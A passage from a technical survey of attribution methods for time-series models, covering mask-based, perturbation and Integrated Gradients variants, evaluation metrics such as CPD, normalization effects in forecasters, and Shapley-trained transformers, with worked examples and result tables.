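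Suppose new readings raise the predicted risk of death from 20% to 80%. If the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 70%, its score is $0.832 - 0.026 = 0.806$. If the new temperature alone would have raised it only to 25%, its score is 0.166. A reading that on its own would have lowered the risk to 10% gets −0.531. (*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* describes FIT the wrong way round, as a method that replaces the reading it scores.)

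FIT credits a reading only for a change in the prediction at the same time step. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) show the effect of this in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, using synthetic series whose label changes after a spike in one channel. FIT's area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.803 when the label changed immediately and 0.002 when it changed two steps later.

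Their own method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), replaces a whole stretch of a channel. Let $i(a, b)$ be the change in the prediction at step $b$ when generated values replace the channel from step $a$ through step $b$. The importance of step $a$ for that prediction is

$$I(a, b) = i(a, b) - i(a+1, b).$$

Suppose a spike at step 5 raises the probability predicted at step 7 by 0.8, and the generated values contain no spike. Replacing steps 4 to 7 or steps 5 to 7 changes the probability by 0.8, while replacing steps 6 to 7 does not change it. The subtraction gives 0.8 to step 5 and zero to steps 4 and 6. WinIT averages these scores over a window of later predictions, and it scored 0.996 on the delayed spikes.

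WinIT's generator uses only readings from before the gap, so it can produce values that conflict with the other channels at the same moment, such as a normal blood pressure during a cardiac arrest. FIT's generator does use the current value of the scored reading.

### Learning which readings to keep

FIT and WinIT test readings one by one, but a model may need several together. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, search for a whole set at once. Their method, Dynamask, assigns each cell a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the reading with the average $\mu$ of its neighbours in time:

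$$\tilde x_{t,c} = m_{t,c}\,x_{t,c} + (1 - m_{t,c})\,\mu_{t,c}.$$

With a reading of 10, a local average of 6 and a mask value of 0.25, the model receives 7. Other versions use an average of past readings, or a blur that widens as the mask value falls. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask $M$ to minimize

$$\text{error}(M) + \lambda_a \lVert \mathrm{sort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{t,c} |m_{t+1,c} - m_{t,c}|.$$

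The error is the difference between the predictions for the altered and the original series. The vector $r_a$ contains zeros followed by ones, with a fraction $a$ of ones, so the middle term pushes that fraction of the mask's values towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The optional last term discourages abrupt changes in the mask over time. Dynamask fits masks of different sizes and takes the smallest whose error stays below a threshold.

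A local average is a poor replacement for masked values in a repetitive signal. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) gives the example of a row of regular spikes followed by a larger one. Even if only the larger spike matters for the prediction, flattening a regular spike makes the series look odd and may change the model's output. Another regular spike would be a better replacement.

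Enguehard's method, usually called ExtrMask, trains a small recurrent network $\mathrm{NN}$ to produce the replacements while it learns the mask:

$$\min_{m,\,\mathrm{NN}}\ \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathrm{NN}(x) \rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x),\, f(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{NN}(x))\bigr).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ keeps the prediction close to the original, and $\odot$ denotes cell-by-cell multiplication. Without the term in $\lambda_2$, the network could copy the series. The mask could then fall to zero everywhere without changing the prediction, and every reading would look unimportant. The $\lambda_2$ penalty prevents this by pulling replacements towards zero, which partly brings back the zero baseline that a learned replacement was meant to avoid.

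### More realistic replacements

ContraLSP, the method that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, tries to make the replacements both uninformative and realistic. It trains the replacement network with the loss

$$\max(0,\, D_{\text{far}} - D_{\text{near}} - 1) + \lVert x^r \rVert_1,$$

where $x^r$ is the replacement for one series, $D_{\text{near}}$ is its average distance to the replacements for similar series, and $D_{\text{far}}$ is its average distance to those for dissimilar series. Training moves each replacement towards the dissimilar group. (The paper wants $D_{\text{far}}$ to be smaller than $D_{\text{near}}$ by a margin of 1. As printed, though, the loss reaches zero even when $D_{\text{far}}$ is larger by 1.)

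The ContraLSP mask consists of gates with a little random noise, clipped to between 0 and 1. The objective adds the expected number of open gates to the prediction error, and a learned trend function keeps the mask smooth over time. A weakness is that replacements for masked values that resemble another class may themselves be evidence for that class. The mask would then mark what separates the two classes, which may be more than is necessary for the prediction.

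*TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory. Under this principle, the kept part of a series should carry as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the full series. A network could satisfy the literal principle by keeping only the first reading for one class and only the last reading for the other. The choice of reading would then reveal the class, although neither reading mattered to the model.

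TimeX++ avoids the trick by checking the kept readings with the original model. One network, trained on the whole dataset, gives every cell a probability $\pi$ of being kept. The method fills the gaps with random noise with the dataset's mean and variance. A second network turns this noise-filled series into one that stays close to it but resembles the real data. The original model's prediction for the new series should match its prediction for the original series.

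To limit how much the mask keeps, TimeX++ adds a penalty for jumps over time and the term

$$\sum_{t,c} \left[\pi_{t,c} \log\frac{\pi_{t,c}}{r} + (1 - \pi_{t,c}) \log\frac{1 - \pi_{t,c}}{1 - r}\right],$$

where $r$ is a target share of kept cells. The paper presents this term as a simplification of an objective that favours clear yes-or-no masks. But the term is smallest when every $\pi$ equals $r$, so on its own it favours undecided ones, and a separate rounding step makes the mask binary. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends TimeX++ to counterfactual explanations, which are altered series that would receive a different prediction.

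A mask value near 1 marks a reading that the prediction depends on. Because masks have no sign, a reading that counted against the prediction can get a value near zero, as can one that had no effect.

### Holding random segments fixed along the path

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) returns to Integrated Gradients, whose attributions do have signs. With a zero baseline, its path scales all readings by the same factor at each step. Halfway along, the series (2, 4, 4, 2) becomes (1, 2, 2, 1), and the middle is still twice as high as the ends. Peaks and rhythms keep their timing, so the gradients never reflect what the model does when part of a pattern disappears.

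TIMING, short for Temporality-Aware Integrated Gradients, breaks the pattern by holding some segments at their real values:

1. Choose a point on the path, given by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. Draw random segments, each a run of consecutive readings in one channel, and leave them unchanged.
3. Multiply all other readings by $\alpha$ and compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability.
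4. Discard the gradients for the readings in the unchanged segments.
5. Repeat with new segments at the other points on the path, average the remaining gradients for each cell, and multiply by the cell's reading.

In the example, holding the two outer readings fixed gives (2, 2, 2, 2) halfway along the path, so the peak has disappeared. If $M$ is 1 for cells that shrink and 0 for cells that stay fixed, the score is

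$$R_{t,c} = x_{t,c} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,c}}\bigl(\alpha M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot x\bigr) \,\middle|\, M_{t,c} = 1\right] d\alpha.$$

On MIMIC-III, Jang and colleagues use 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours each, so more than half the cells have their real values at any point on the path. This should keep the inputs closer to real data, although the ends of the segments can create sudden jumps.

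Running Integrated Gradients with 50 path points for each of 50 masks would take 2,500 gradient computations. Jang and colleagues prove that averaging over masks and integrating along the path can happen in either order if the gradients are bounded. Drawing one new mask at each path point therefore estimates the same quantity with 50 gradient computations. In their tests, TIMING took about 0.04 seconds per patient.

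The TIMING paper also proves that its method keeps two properties of Integrated Gradients. TIMING satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only gradients of the model's function. It also satisfies sensitivity, which requires a nonzero score for a cell if the input differs from the baseline only in that cell and the outputs differ.

Conservation no longer holds, so the scores need not sum to the output. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), and suppose each factor stays fixed half the time. As $x_1$ shrinks to 0, its average gradient is 1 if $x_2$ stays fixed and ½ if $x_2$ shrinks too. Each factor therefore scores 0.75, halfway between the ½ it gets from Integrated Gradients and its leave-one-out score of 1. The two scores sum to 1.5, although the output is 1.

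The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so holding segments fixed doesn't change the scores. TIMING therefore gives the same conflicting scores as Integrated Gradients for the two forecasting models that agree on all real data.

### Opposite effects that cancel

Jang and colleagues argue that standard removal tests have underrated Integrated Gradients. In an additive model where four readings contribute +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and +0.1 to the output, ranking them correctly by size puts the first two on top, but removing both leaves the output unchanged because they cancel. Removing the two smallest changes the output by 0.2, so the test gives a better score to a ranking that wrongly puts those two first.

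Recording the change after each removal avoids the cancellation. The two largest readings then produce changes of $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$, and the two smallest produce $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. Jang and colleagues turn this into a measure called cumulative prediction difference (CPD):

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bigl\lVert F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \bigr\rVert_1.$$

Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the series without the $k$ cells that have the largest absolute scores, and $F$ is the vector of class probabilities. Higher is better. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but removes the cells with the smallest absolute scores first, so lower is better. Both measures add up the changes in all classes, so in a two-class task, a fall in one class's probability from 60% to 50% counts as 0.2.

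The table shows results for a recurrent network on MIMIC-III, with removed readings replaced by zeros. The older measure is the share of predictions that stay the same after removal, and lower is better.

| Method | Unchanged, top 10% removed | Unchanged, top 20% removed | CPD, top 50 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.342 |
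| Integrated Gradients, signed | 0.855 | | 0.248 |
| ExtrMask | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | | 0.974 | 0.052 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.027 |
| WinIT | | 0.989 | 0.020 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.921 | 0.013 |

The unsigned version of Integrated Gradients ranks cells by absolute score. The signed version ranks the strongest evidence for the prediction first, so the removals all push the prediction in the same direction. Changing only the order makes Integrated Gradients the best method on the older measure at 10%, but lowers its CPD.

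ContraLSP has the lowest CPD in the table, but it is the best method on the older measure when 20% of the readings are removed. When 10% are removed, it does worse on that measure than every method except TimeX++.

Jang and colleagues conclude that the older measure is flawed, but the two tests also answer different questions. When readings with opposite effects cancel out, that is part of how the model reached its output. A doctor who asks what supported a prediction wants the readings that weaken it when removed together, and ExtrMask finds these much better than TIMING does. Removing ExtrMask's top 20% of readings lowered the predicted class's probability by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 for TIMING's. CPD is better for finding every influential reading, whether it raised or lowered that probability.

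In tests with CPP, readings that the mask methods ExtrMask and ContraLSP ranked as unimportant still changed the predictions considerably. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the methods' near-zero scores for readings that count against the prediction.

### What can raise a CPD score

In an additive model, CPD is the sum of the absolute effects of the removed cells, so the order of removal doesn't matter. Most classifiers convert a sum of evidence into a probability that flattens out near 0 and 1, so the order does matter for them.

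Suppose four readings add +3, +3, −3 and −3 to a logit that totals zero, giving a probability of 50%. Removing both positive readings first takes the probability from 50% to 4.7%, 0.2%, 4.7% and back to 50%, and the absolute changes add up to 0.995. Alternating positive and negative readings moves it between 50% and 4.7% four times, for a total of 1.81. Both orders remove the same four readings, and ranking by absolute score allows either because the scores are tied. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs can inflate CPD, and warn against using the signs to choose the order.

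The scores also depend on which values replace the removed ones. On MIMIC-III, TIMING scores 0.366 and Integrated Gradients 0.342 when the replacements are zeros. TIMING's lead shrinks when each channel's average is used instead, with scores of 0.177 and 0.172 and standard errors of 0.011. TIMING's path leads towards zero, so a test that inserts zeros may favour it. Its advantage also varies widely between datasets. In a test with zeros on simulated boiler faults, TIMING scored 1.578 and Integrated Gradients 0.752. On the power use of two freezers, they scored 0.409 and 0.405, with standard errors of about 0.11.

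The tests also differ in how many cells they remove. CPD removes 50 cells, about 3% of the MIMIC-III grid, whereas the older measure removes 10% or 20%. A nearly binary mask can give hundreds of cells almost the same top score, so the choice of which 50 to remove first is partly arbitrary. This may help explain why, for a convolutional network, ContraLSP scored higher than TIMING on the older measure but lower on CPD. Removing the top 20% of cells changed 42% of the predictions for ContraLSP and 13% for TIMING, but their CPD scores were 0.132 and 1.173.

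### Preparing the model for missing readings

CPD leaves open the problem that removing readings creates off-distribution inputs. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by replacing a random 0% to 80% of each series with noise during training, in blocks of one to seven steps. The test then replaces readings with the same kind of noise, which the model has already learned to handle.

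One synthetic dataset requires a model to recognize frequencies. Each series has six channels of 500 steps, and two of the channels each contain a 100-step wave. The class depends on whether the sum of the two waves' frequencies exceeds a threshold. A raised or lowered average, the main clue in the benchmark of Ismail and colleagues, would not help the model identify the class.

For each method, Turbé and colleagues removed the readings with positive scores, from the highest down, and measured the relative drop in the predicted class's probability. The table shows the area under the curve of this drop for the synthetic data and for electrocardiograms, where higher is better. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the inputs.

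| Method | Recurrent: synthetic | Recurrent: heart | Convolutional: synthetic | Convolutional: heart | Transformer: synthetic | Transformer: heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.554 | 0.348 | 0.757 | 0.341 | 0.943 | 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.480 | 0.326 | 0.659 | 0.313 | 0.929 | 0.581 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.262 | 0.673 | 0.357 | 0.943 | 0.584 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.439 | 0.156 | 0.717 | 0.465 | 0.800 | 0.539 |
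| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.099 | 0.335 | 0.025 | 0.362 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.302 | 0.088 | 0.312 | 0.047 | 0.407 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling is best or tied for best everywhere except on the convolutional network for heart data, but it is also the slowest of the six methods tested. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, but it does about as well as chance. With 3,000 cells in each synthetic series, it probably had too few samples for a good estimate. Among the faster methods, Integrated Gradients is best for the recurrent network, DeepSHAP for the convolutional one, and Integrated Gradients or Gradient SHAP for the transformer.

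A second measure combines this area with the area $B$ under the curve for removing the lowest positive scores first, which should be small:

$$F_1 = \frac{A\,(1 - B)}{A + (1 - B)},$$

where $A$ is the area in the table. Turbé and colleagues describe it as a harmonic mean, but the formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so a perfect method would score ½. It mostly gives the same ranking, except that DeepSHAP overtakes Shapley sampling on the convolutional network for the synthetic data.

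They also checked whether the sizes of the scores are meaningful. If they are, removing readings that hold 30% of the positive relevance should cause about 30% of the drop caused by removing all of it. None of the six methods showed this proportionality, and the deviations varied with the network and the dataset. The scores therefore work as a ranking, but a score of 0.1 for an output of 1 doesn't mean that the reading accounts for a tenth of the prediction.

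The transformer trained on heart data had learned to recognize right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The validated map, produced by Shapley sampling, marked one compact part of the trace that cardiologists also examine. It also showed that the model relied almost entirely on one lead, although doctors usually check others as well.

This test requires control over training. A model that a hospital already uses was not trained on noise-filled gaps, and retraining it would produce a different model. Training and testing also match only approximately, because training removes random blocks while the test removes readings that an attribution method has selected.

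A method can also have a good average even if it explains some series poorly. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore plots the distribution of the drops over all series in a dataset. This can distinguish a method that works moderately well on every series from one that has the same average but fails completely on some.

### Rankings that change with the test

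On MIMIC-III, Leung and colleagues ranked WinIT first and Integrated Gradients last, with drops in the model's accuracy measure of 0.099 and 0.020 respectively. In tests by Jang and colleagues, Integrated Gradients outperformed WinIT, with a CPD of 0.342 against 0.020.

Part of the difference comes from how the test removes readings. Neighbouring readings in the same channel often reveal a missing value, so Leung and colleagues also overwrote all later readings in that channel with the last value before the gap. Marking an early reading therefore removes much more data than marking a late one. Integrated Gradients mostly marked recent readings, probably because gradients fade over many steps in recurrent networks.

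Leung and colleagues also tried stopping the overwriting once the channel had changed by one standard deviation, and fixing the total number of overwritten readings. WinIT still ranked first, but both changes altered how the gradient methods ranked against FIT and simpler removal methods.

Tests on synthetic data with known answers are also inconclusive. Three studies used versions of the same benchmark, in which a series switches between two hidden states and the state determines which of two channels sets the label. The table gives precision and recall, both averaged over thresholds.

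| Method | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Enguehard | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.34, 0.51 |
| ExtrMask | | 0.89, 0.78 | 0.56, 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.49, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.44 | 0.94, 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.57, 0.20 | 0.92, 0.45 | 0.93, 0.36 |
| FIT | 0.44, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.55 | 0.48, 0.61 |

Dynamask has the highest precision in the study that introduced it and the lowest in the most recent one. ExtrMask's recall falls from 0.78 to 0.01, which means its mask was close to zero almost everywhere, including on the correct cells. The data, trained models and mask settings all differ somewhat between the studies. The studies may also have rescaled signed scores differently, which could explain the large jump in precision for LIME and DeepLIFT.

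The recall measure is also flawed, because it gives higher scores to masks that look binary, even when the true contributions differ in size. It averages over thresholds on scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, so a correct cell with a rescaled score of 0.14 adds only 0.14 to the average. In one test by Crabbé and van der Schaar, the model added up the squares of a few chosen cells and ignored the rest. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each chosen cell its square and every other cell zero, which is exactly right. Its precision was 0.99, but its recall was only 0.14, because a few large squares made the other rescaled scores small. Dynamask had a recall of 0.58 in the same test because it gave the chosen cells more similar values.

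Near-binary masks can also benefit from how a metric is calculated. In tests by Leung and colleagues on another version of the two-state data, Dynamask had the highest area under the precision–recall curve of all methods, at 0.278. The calculation joined points on the curve with straight lines, and Dynamask's many tied scores leave wide gaps between those points. Without the straight lines, Dynamask's area fell to 0.038, while the other methods' areas barely changed.

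*xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that generates series with known informative regions, includes several measures. One is the share of relevance inside the region, and another checks only whether the highest score falls there. An attribution map that peaks inside the region but has most of its relevance elsewhere scores well on the second measure and badly on the first.

Results can differ between the classes of one dataset. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compared removal tests with tests against known answers on simple one-channel series. The two often differed on which class had the better explanations.

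## Attribution for transformers trained on time series

In a transformer trained on time series, the attention and normalization layers disrupt the way relevance adds up, and individual input readings mean little on their own. How the model turns these readings into tokens also affects what a score for one time step can mean.

### Patches of readings

Many of these models combine several readings into one token. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) describes how TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on 100 billion readings, cuts a series into patches of consecutive readings. Each patch becomes one token. If a patch holds 16 readings, a series of 512 readings becomes 32 tokens, and attention compares 256 times fewer pairs.

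In the simplest design, a linear layer turns the patch into a vector, so the ε-rule can carry relevance back to individual readings, but the results can be hard to use. Suppose one entry of the vector measures the change between two neighbouring readings, with weights of −1 and 1. For readings of 100 and 102, the entry is 2. If its relevance is also 2, the rule assigns −100 to the first reading and 102 to the second. The patch's total relevance of 2 is much easier to interpret. However, patch boundaries are arbitrary, so the same short spike may fall inside one patch or be split between two, depending on where the window starts.

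According to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), the first Chronos models instead rescale the series and round each reading to one of a fixed set of levels, which serve as the model's vocabulary. Gradient methods can score the vector that the model looks up for a level, but not the reading itself. A tiny change in the reading usually leaves the level unchanged, so the derivative is zero.

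### Channels handled separately or jointly

PatchTST, a widely used forecasting transformer, applies the same network to each channel separately. Its forecast for one channel cannot depend on another, so all attribution scores between channels are zero, even when the channels are closely related in the data.

Other transformers put all the channels at one time step into a single token. Attention then moves the channels together, and only the weights of the first layer distinguish them. This could partly explain why Ismail and colleagues found scores that mark the right time step but the wrong channel, although they also found this in networks without attention. The iTransformer instead makes each channel's whole history one token, so attention compares channels and only the first layer distinguishes the time steps.

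### Standardizing each series

Series differ in level and scale, so most recent forecasting models standardize each input window by its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then undo this at the end. The method is called reversible instance normalization, or RevIN. If $g$ is the network's output in standardized units, the steps are

$$\tilde x_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat y = \sigma\, g(\tilde x) + \mu.$$

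The original RevIN also has a learned scale and shift, which *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) found to be unnecessary. The paper tested PatchTST on customers and dates that were not in the training data. For day-ahead electricity use, with a week of readings as input, RevIN cut the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.93. On road traffic, it raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30.

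The consequences of RevIN for attribution described here are derived from the formulas, not from experiments. The derivations ignore the small constant that implementations add to the variance.

A classifier standardizes its input but does not undo this at the output. Multiplying the whole series by a constant therefore leaves the output unchanged, and by the same scaling argument as for LayerNorm, the Gradient × Input scores sum to zero. If the model standardizes each channel separately, the scores sum to zero within every channel. Adding up the signed scores for each lead of a twelve-lead electrocardiogram would then give zero for every lead, so the totals could not show which lead mattered. Treating $\sigma$ as a constant, as CP-LRP and AttnLRP do inside the network, removes this cancellation.

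A forecaster puts the scale back. If all readings double, the forecast doubles, so the Gradient × Input scores sum to the forecast. But the input reaches the forecast by three routes: the mean added at the end, the scale applied at the end, and the network. For a window of $L$ readings, with $\sigma$ computed using $L-1$,

$$x_i \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_i} = \frac{x_i}{L} + g\,\frac{x_i (x_i - \mu)}{(L-1)\,\sigma} + \sigma x_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}.$$

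Over the window, the first term sums to $\mu$, the second to $\sigma g$ and the third to zero. The total is correct, but the path through the network contributes nothing to it.

If the readings are 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a network that returns the last standardized reading outputs 1. Reversing the standardization gives a forecast of 3, a copy of the last reading.

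| Route | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean added at the end | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Scale applied at the end | −0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Network | 0.17 | −0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The final scores are right because the forecast depends only on the last reading. However, they describe the whole pipeline, not just the network. If the network always returned zero, the forecast would be the mean, 2, and the readings would still score 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

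The sums can mislead when the input has several channels. Suppose a model forecasts the load on a power grid from past load and temperature, each standardized separately. Scaling the temperature series doesn't change the forecast, so the temperature scores sum to zero and the load scores sum to the whole forecast. Anyone comparing these sums would conclude that temperature didn't matter, even if it changed the forecast a great deal. Adding up the scores' absolute values avoids this.

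For a forecaster that standardizes its input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline doesn't improve on gradient times input, because it gives exactly the same scores. Shrinking the whole series towards zero doesn't change the standardized input, so the gradients stay the same along the path.

Moving the scores from readings to frequencies separates two of the parts. Adding a constant to every reading adds the same constant to the forecast, so the forecast's derivatives with respect to the readings sum to 1. With Gradient × Input and a virtual inspection layer, the series' mean therefore gets a score of $\mu$, and the waves' scores sum to the remaining $\sigma g$. In the example, the mean gets 2 and the waves get 1.

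These results depend on straight-line rescaling. *NoRIN* (2026) replaces it with a nonlinear transformation, for which the sums need not hold.

### Recovering which series drive which

In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) used attribution to look for causal relationships in the data instead of explaining a single forecast. They trained a transformer to predict the next value of every variable, with a separate token for each variable at each time step. They computed AttnLRP scores for each prediction and averaged the scores' absolute values over many samples. For each target, they treated the past readings with the highest averages as its causes.

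The justification is a theorem. Under certain conditions, a past reading is a direct cause of a variable exactly when the variable's probability distribution, given the whole past, is sensitive to that reading. The main conditions are:

- Unobserved influences must not make a variable depend on past readings other than its true causes.
- Causes act only after a delay, never within the same time step.
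- The input window reaches back far enough to include every cause.
- Influences do not cancel exactly.

The proof also assumes that the readings can vary independently over some range. This rules out the earlier example in which the second value is always half the first and two different models make identical forecasts.

The theorem concerns squared derivatives, but the method uses relevance, which multiplies a modified derivative by the input reading. Wang and colleagues treat relevance as a stand-in for the squared derivative. As a check, they changed each input by one standard deviation, and the effects on the predictions correlated strongly with the relevance scores.

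They tested the method on simulated data with known causes. The table compares its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (1 is perfect), with those of three established causal-discovery methods. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the data have 10 variables and delays of up to five steps.

| Simulated data | Transformer with AttnLRP | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
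| Linear | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Linear, delays of up to 50 steps | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Neural-network effects, noise added afterwards | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Neural-network effects, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

On linear data, VAR-LiNGAM matches or slightly beats the transformer until the delays grow to 50 steps, where VAR-LiNGAM scores zero and the transformer has a modest lead over DYNOTEARS. The transformer's large advantage is on nonlinear data with 100 variables, while PCMCI roughly matches it on the neural-network data. The reported precision and recall imply that the transformer method picked three causes per target, which gave it an advantage because the simulator was set to produce an average of three.

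The same rule distorts the test with hidden variables. When 10 variables were hidden, precision fell to 0.44, and Wang and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to learn spurious links in such cases. But recall stayed at 1.00. Together, these figures imply that only about 13 true links remained among the 10 visible variables, while the rule still picked 30, so more than half of its picks had to be wrong. The test therefore doesn't measure how badly the transformer handles hidden causes, though they are a real problem in principle. For example, a storm may move one sensor now and another an hour later, and the first will then help to predict the second without affecting it.

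On CausalTime, a benchmark based on real data, the transformer ranked fourth of 16 methods on air quality, second on traffic and sixth on medical data by area under the ROC curve. A simple two-layer network with the same kind of gradient scores did better on air quality (0.913 against 0.866) and medical data (0.872 against 0.724). This fits the theory, which applies to any model that predicts well enough, but weakens the title's suggestion that transformers are special.

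Wang and colleagues also tried to infer causes from attention weights. This worked fairly well in a one-layer transformer but revealed little in a deeper one. They did not compare AttnLRP with plain gradients, so it is unclear how much AttnLRP's special rules contributed.

### Training a model to accept missing inputs

Computing Shapley values requires the model's output with some inputs left out. Suppose a load forecast is 10 with no inputs, 13 with yesterday's load, 11 with the temperature and 15 with both. Yesterday's load adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The temperature's Shapley value is 1.5. Most models can't run with an input missing, so explanation software fills the gap with sampled values, which is slow and can produce a temperature of 30 °C in winter.

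*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz et al., 2025) introduces SHAPformer, a transformer trained to forecast with some inputs missing. It forecasts a week of hourly electricity load from the previous week's load and from covariates (other series, such as temperature and holidays). In each training example, every day of past load and every covariate has a 50% chance of being hidden. To hide an input, the program sets its attention scores to minus infinity, so the softmax gives it zero weight. An ordinary transformer can run with the same mask, but it might behave arbitrarily because it wasn't trained with inputs hidden.

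The load data have 13 groups of inputs, seven for the past days and six for the covariates. SHAPformer runs once on every combination of these groups, or 8,192 times. The table compares the time SHAPformer takes to produce one explanation with the time taken by two methods that explain an ordinary transformer by sampling missing values.

| Method | Load data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings, sampled values | 484 s | 1,124 s |
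| Groups of readings, sampled values | 3.5 s | 7.8 s |
| SHAPformer: groups of readings, masked attention | 0.6 s | 21.9 s |

Most of the speedup comes from grouping the readings. On the synthetic data, SHAPformer was slower than grouped sampling, although it covers all combinations while the sampling methods used only ten random orderings. SHAPformer's forecast error was about 1% higher than the ordinary transformer's (265.9 megawatts against 263.1), and training took about 13 times as long on the load data.

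On synthetic data with known answers, SHAPformer's scores were close to correct, except that they understated the effect of the month. Hertel and colleagues argue that the scores are true both to the model and to the data, but like the observational Shapley values discussed earlier, they can credit an input that the model ignores when nothing is missing. This can happen because a model trained with some inputs missing learns to make the best forecast from the rest, so it implicitly fills in likely values. The synthetic test also favours this kind of score, because its correct answers account for the dependencies between inputs.

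Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, go further and train the transformer to output the explanation too. Their model, ShapTST, has a second output that estimates a Shapley value $\phi_i$ for each cell. Training hides random time steps, channels or blocks of cells by setting them to zero, and minimizes

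$$\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr)^2,$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when it can read only the cells in $S$. If reading those cells raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.7, their scores should sum to 0.5. At the end, the method spreads any remaining error equally over all cells, so that the scores sum to the full change in the output. This gives a small score even to cells that had no effect.

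Cheng and colleagues compared ShapTST with TimeSHAP, which computes Shapley values by running a trained model many times. On four classification datasets, ShapTST was 3.5 to 4.7 times as fast and about equally faithful (0.688 versus 0.650 on the first dataset, and within 0.01 on the others). The pretraining also improved the accuracy of a basic transformer on all four datasets, but made little difference to a stronger one.

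They also used the scores to control what the model relies on. In one experiment, they added noise to a sensor and penalized the model for giving that sensor a large Shapley value. Predictions became much more stable under strong noise and slightly worse under weak noise. This kind of training could lower the sensor's score in the explanation output while the prediction still depends on the sensor. The greater stability suggests that this didn't happen here, at least not entirely.

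### A linear decomposition inside the classifier

*TimeSliver* replaces the transformer with a classifier that is easier to take apart. A convolution turns each short segment $k$ of the series into a feature vector $Q_k$. Separately, the model sorts the readings into a few levels and records in $Z_k$ how often each level occurs in the segment. It multiplies the two and adds up the products over all segments,

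$$P_{ij} = \sum_k Z_{ki}\, Q_{kj},$$

and a linear layer turns $P$ into the class logits.

Everything after the segment features is therefore a sum over segments. If $g_{ij}$ is the derivative of a logit with respect to $P_{ij}$, segment $k$ contributes exactly $\sum_{ij} g_{ij} Z_{ki} Q_{kj}$, and these contributions add up to the logit apart from the bias. The published scores, however, come from separating positive from negative products and dividing each group by its largest member. If three segments contribute 4, 2 and −2 through one entry of $P$ with a derivative of 1, their positive scores are 1, 0.5 and 0 and their negative scores are 0, 0 and 1, so the sizes no longer show that the first segment mattered twice as much as the third.

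The scores identify the right time steps well. On four synthetic datasets, their area under the precision–recall curve was 0.94–0.99, compared with 0.67–0.96 for the best competitor on each. One competing method, which traced attention weights through a transformer, did no better than random scores on any of the four. Weighting the attention by gradients raised its area under the curve from 0.08–0.35 to 0.54–0.67.

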